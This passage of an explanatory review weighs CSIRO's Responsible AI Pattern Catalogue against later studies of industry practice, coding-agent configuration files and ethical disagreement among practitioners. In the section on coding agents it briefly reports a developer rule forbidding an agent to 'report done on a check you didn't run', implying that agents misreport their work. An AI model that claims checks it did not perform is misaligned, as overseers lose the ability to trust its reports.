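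The text of the 2023 catalogue describes 55 patterns, of which 24 concern governance, 17 process and 14 products. Governance is now the largest group, although the project began by treating ethics largely as an engineering problem. The online version, CSIRO's *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, also maps the patterns to the European Union's AI Act and to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. It links to a separate catalogue for AI agents.

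### The chatbot case study

Lu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Developing Responsible Chatbots for Financial Services*, count 63 patterns: 24 for governance, 17 for process and 22 for products. But they list only 21 product patterns. Seven of those are absent from the catalogue's text. These seven deal with privacy, fairness and explainability, and include a "discrimination mitigator" and a "secure aggregator". The authors had called such algorithmic solutions too narrow on their own, but evidently still wanted them in the collection.

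The paper, whose authors include staff of the bank Westpac and the software company Atlassian, sets out to evaluate how useful the catalogue is. It follows the development of a chatbot on IBM's Watson Assistant platform through planning, design, implementation, testing, deployment and monitoring. At each stage the authors identify risks and recommend patterns to reduce them. For instance, they recommend a more diverse team if the people writing the chatbot's answers all have similar backgrounds.

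A pattern can turn a general aim into a specific requirement. In one example, an Indigenous customer wants a bank's chatbot to answer in both English and an Indigenous language. The resulting requirement is that every response must come with several language options, including an Indigenous one. A tester can easily check whether the option exists. But the requirement does not specify which of Australia's many Indigenous languages the bank should offer, and a chatbot with a poor translation would pass.

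Lu and colleagues conclude that the case study demonstrates the catalogue's usefulness. It does show that someone who knows the catalogue can find a relevant pattern for each risk they think of. The exercise also exposed gaps in the catalogue, since the researchers added two patterns along the way, blind testing and k-fold cross-validation. In k-fold cross-validation, developers split their data into several parts and test the model on each part in turn after training it on the rest.

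But the paper illustrates the patterns without testing them. It includes no comparison with a team that worked without the catalogue, no study of developers using it, and no measure of whether the resulting chatbot treated customers better. Researchers could test the catalogue by giving it to some of a bank's teams and not others, then asking independent reviewers to look for problems in what each team built. In the September 2023 version of the catalogue, Lu and colleagues said they still planned to validate its usefulness and effectiveness in industrial projects.

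## Where other researchers disagree and what the evidence shows

Lu and colleagues based their account of AI practice on interviews at one employer, and the design patterns they proposed were largely untested. Researchers elsewhere have since studied many more developers. Some of these researchers doubt that the gap between principles and practice is an engineering problem at all.

### From one agency to AI developers in general

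Lu and colleagues interviewed people from only one organisation, CSIRO, but believe their study is "generalisable to most AI system development teams". They reason that CSIRO's teams work in several fields, serve different customers and have their own cultures, and that the interviewees held a range of roles. Sanderson and colleagues, using the same interviews, say only that the study "can be relevant to many" researchers and development teams.

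The weaker wording is easier to defend because everyone interviewed worked for one public research agency, CSIRO. The variety of interviewees within CSIRO reduces the risk that the findings reflect one field or rank, but Lu and colleagues note that most interviewees worked mainly on research projects and concentrated on models.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) is the best check on the findings. It reviews 161 empirical studies published between 2019 and August 2025. It excludes studies whose only participants were academic researchers or public-sector developers, so it mostly describes the workplaces that the CSIRO interviews missed.

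The CSIRO interviewees look typical on several points. More than 100 of the papers report that guidance and tools are too abstract for everyday development, and more than 120 report that practitioners lack expertise or training. Deng and colleagues also found that existing tools concentrate on a model's outputs and neglect earlier stages, such as choosing the problem and labelling the data. This supports Lu and colleagues' complaint that ethics work is too narrow.

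But none of the 13 CSIRO findings concerns budgets, deadlines or management, while a lack of organisational support is the obstacle that industry studies report most often. Nearly all these studies mention it, and practitioners describe small teams, short deadlines and managers who object when ethics work delays a launch. Perhaps the agency's scientists faced less commercial pressure, or perhaps the subject didn't come up because the interviewers asked about principles and tools. Either way, a reader who treated the findings as representative of industry would underestimate how much ethics work depends on employers.

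The findings may also be out of date. The interviews took place in early 2021, and studies from 2019 to 2022 often found that developers did not consider fairness or explainability relevant to their work. Those who did test for fairness usually improvised. Studies since 2023 describe dedicated roles, established testing procedures and more standardised documentation. Emmanuelle Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and they perceived a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. At some companies, documentation for continuous model evaluation now counts towards employees' performance targets. "Done once and forget" may therefore describe practice in 2021 better than in 2026. However, most of the reviewed studies concern predictive models, and Deng and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings apply to generative AI.

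The review gives two incompatible figures for the share of studies with American participants, about 80% and about 38%. It also cites Sanderson and colleagues' paper as evidence that Australia's principles shaped practitioners' awareness, although the interviewers had given every participant a summary of those principles beforehand. It cites the same paper for a finding about product managers and compliance staff, but none of the 21 interviewees had such a job. The broad trends are more reliable than any single citation because they rest on dozens of studies.

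Researchers in Gothenburg reached a conclusion close to CSIRO's. For *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025), Murali Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues interviewed seven practitioners, surveyed 51 and asked four industry experts to comment on the results. They concluded that teams fail to build ethical decisions into the software lifecycle and lack practical frameworks for doing so. The experts agreed that monitoring after deployment is useful, but one said it depends on whether the organisation can pay for it.

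This is independent support from industry, but it is limited. The researchers recruited interviewees through their own contacts, and four of the seven named software alone as their main expertise. Only 27.5% of survey respondents worked in both software and AI. The survey answers are also more positive than the conclusion, since most respondents rated their organisation's decision-making on responsible AI positively. The most telling result is that about 30% never worked with non-technical experts such as ethicists or lawyers, even though two-thirds thought collaboration across disciplines was important or extremely critical.

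Lu and colleagues also said that, as far as they knew, theirs was the first in-depth study of practitioners' perceptions of AI ethics principles and their implementation. Deng and colleagues count two industry studies of responsible AI in 2019 and 11 in 2020, all published before the CSIRO interviews began. In 2019, Holstein and colleagues asked industry practitioners what they needed to make machine learning fairer. In 2020, Orr and Davis examined how AI practitioners attribute ethical responsibility, and Vakkuri and colleagues reported on the state of AI ethics in industry. The preprint itself cites another 2020 study, in which Madaio and colleagues designed fairness checklists with practitioners.

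The claim is hard to defend as worded. Some of the earlier studies covered only one principle, so the CSIRO team may have been the first to interview developers about a government's whole list of principles. That would be a much smaller claim, and the yearly counts can't confirm it.

### Whether patterns and tools change what teams build

The case for patterns is strongest where developers have already adopted the techniques behind them. In 2021, Lu and colleagues listed known uses that included two toolkits for measuring whether a model treats groups differently, Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. They also listed model cards, which are standard summaries of a model's purpose and performance. Deng and colleagues found that few practitioners knew the fairness toolkits before 2022. Since 2023, researchers have described teams using the toolkits to audit products and adapting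 them to their own needs. Model cards have also spread. Practitioners said a Google design guidebook helped them notice risks to customers that they had overlooked.

Teams can find a solution in a pattern, but they still need the knowledge to apply it. Balayn, one of the reviewers, and colleagues reported in 2023 that many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then justified the model with the ones they picked. In an earlier study by Deng, participants tried to remove bias by deleting people's sex from the data, which often fails because a model can infer it from other details. Other researchers found that practitioners often lacked a basic understanding of federated learning, one of the 17 CSIRO patterns.

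Another problem is that patterns are general by design, so each team has to adapt them. A bank has to follow fair-lending law and may face limits on collecting demographic data, while a hospital needs tools that reflect clinical guidelines. Only 19 of the 161 papers proposed something designed for a particular application, field or stage of development. The template's applicability heading should help, but the preprint's entries under it are only grades such as High and Medium.

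Very little of this research can establish cause and effect. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so most of the evidence on whether tools help is what practitioners told researchers. Deng and colleagues excluded purely technical evaluations, which test tools without human participants. Such evaluations can show that an algorithm reduces a measured bias, but not whether or how a team with a deadline would use it.

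In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) also cite the CSIRO patterns among the valuable frameworks available, but argue that evidence of how such frameworks work when teams use them is missing. They studied an AI startup with about ten people in development and related roles. Jarvers, who was the company's AI governance officer, drew 14 requirements from the European Union's AI Act. In a workshop, the developers compared these with their existing work and chose priorities. The researchers then followed the implementation of three requirements.

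The developers favoured requirements that served users or their own development needs, and regarded those meant for verification as box-ticking. This is a problem for patterns such as the audit black box, whose main purpose is to let other people check what happened. The company held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos point out that certifying an organisation doesn't automatically make its developers aware of what each product must do. Anyone relying on the ethical credentials pattern faces the same problem. A study of one startup by one of its own employees can't establish how common these attitudes are, but it does trace the path from a written rule to a real team's work.

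### Principles in the instructions for coding agents

Developers also leave written evidence of which principles they act on. They guide coding agents, which are AI systems that write and change software, with configuration files, many of which contain instructions in ordinary language. In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) examined 40,079 of these files from 8,893 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They used two language models to find passages that matched any of Australia's eight principles, and checked samples by hand. They estimate that about 85% of the files they flagged were relevant, and that they found about 89% of all relevant files.

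At least one such passage appeared in 39.4% of the files and 61.5% of the projects. Many were specific enough to check. One file required a human to review, understand and be able to explain every change before submitting it. Another forbade the agent to "report done on a check you didn't run". Rules that make an agent wait for human approval serve much the same purpose as the CSIRO decision mode switcher. Developers can evidently turn some principles into working rules, although nothing in the study suggests they needed a catalogue to do so.

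The files cover the principles very unevenly. Accountability appeared in 20.6% of files, transparency in 16.0%, privacy and security in 15.1%, and reliability and safety in 14.4%. These four principles also came up most often in the CSIRO interviews, though in a different order. Contestability and human-centred values each appeared in 1.2% of files, and wellbeing in 0.6%. Fairness appeared in 5.6%, but none of the 93 fairness files that the researchers read closely concerned discrimination or bias. They dealt with matters such as translation and access for people with disabilities.

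Most of the rules protect people close to the work, such as developers and project maintainers, and few mention society or the environment. The startup's developers had similar priorities. Without outside pressure, teams seem likely to put into practice the principles that also make their own work easier.

Gao and colleagues warn that some of the passages may reflect good engineering with no ethical motive. They also did not test whether agents obey the instructions. Ethical content was less common in settings files and in hooks, which are scripts that can enforce a rule automatically. The researchers recommend using both to back up written instructions. A configuration file can also work against a principle, as when one required that "Nothing carries AI attribution", which removes a form of transparency that other projects demand.

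### Whether there is a gap to close

Lu and colleagues assume that the principles come first and that developers then need help applying them. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, argue that this account leaves out how people come to see something as an ethical problem. In their view, institutions and professions shape which concerns people notice, how much weight they give them and whether they can act on them.

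Another study drew on interviews with 14 people who design, study or govern AI systems for combating human trafficking. They worked for police, charities, research bodies and businesses, and most shared a commitment to fighting exploitation, yet they disagreed about what responsible design required. The choice of field helps the study's argument because the pursuit of profit is a less obvious explanation for this disagreement than for a technology company's neglect of its principles.

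Privacy is the clearest example. One participant's organisation had built a chatbot for people who might be victims, and assumed that an abuser could be looking over the user's shoulder. The chatbot has no accounts, collects no internet addresses, and resets after two hours of inactivity, because a traceable record could expose a victim. Another participant, who gathered intelligence from the dark web, thought that protecting data at all costs hindered the cause, and wanted to extract as much from the data as possible to find victims.

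A general pattern can't settle that disagreement. An audit black box would make the investigator's system more accountable, but in the chatbot it could create the record the designers were trying to avoid. Do-Ngoc and Carmel add that a review of a finished system can easily miss a decision not to collect something, because that decision leaves nothing to inspect.

They describe several points at which a concern can disappear. The last column below applies their examples to the CSIRO patterns.

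| What happens to the concern | Example from the interviews | What a pattern could do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody recognises it | An investigator who linked visa, travel and financial data had little to say about racial profiling | Bring in reviewers who might notice it |
| Something else outweighs it | A participant working on supply-chain software said revenue had to come first | Record the trade-off, without changing the incentive |
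| People can't act on it | A developer on a fellowship lacked the resources to work with the intended users | Very little without money and authority |
| The solution doesn't last | Tools fell out of use after staff left | Assign someone to maintain the system |

Ruster and Davis had already challenged the usual picture in their 2025 paper *The Gaps that Never Were*, based on fieldwork with three AI startups. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos quote their conclusion that principles and practices are "integrated, nonlinear, and dynamically evolving". On this view, developers don't start with a finished principle and implement it; they work out what fairness means partly by building something and running into difficulties. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos accept the point but still see a use for practical methods, and they meant their workshop to support that continuing negotiation.

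Lu and colleagues have a reasonable reply, because they never confined the work to programmers. In the preprint, they wanted a wide range of people, including cultural experts and end users, to help analyse and check ethical requirements. Governance later became the largest group in their catalogue, and several of Do-Ngoc and Carmel's proposals would fit there, such as recording who made a trade-off and why, or deciding who is responsible after deployment. The two sides disagree more about theory than about what an organisation should do.

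Governance patterns only partly answer the objection. Somebody must still notice a problem before looking for a pattern to solve it. An organisation can also adopt a pattern, such as setting up an ethics committee, without changing its decisions. Deng and colleagues call this symbolic compliance. They compare it to how some American employers responded to anti-discrimination law, setting up personnel procedures that courts accepted as evidence of diligence even where practices stayed the same. They also report that algorithm review boards remain rare and often lack clear authority or resources.

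Do-Ngoc and Carmel's evidence also has limits. They relied on participants' own accounts, did not observe any system in use, and interviewed no survivors of trafficking. They chose a small, mixed group to develop a theory and do not claim that the group represents AI development generally. Their field is also unusual because people disagree about what counts as trafficking and most cases stay hidden. Forecasting grass yields involves fewer such problems, and a drone's off switch that fails because the radio link is down mostly needs an engineering fix.

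The CSIRO interviews can't show which of the two views is right, because the interviewers started from a list of principles and skipped the stage where Do-Ngoc and Carmel say some concerns are already lost. In a fairer test, interviewers would first ask developers to describe their projects, note which ethical problems the developers raised unprompted, and only then show them the list.
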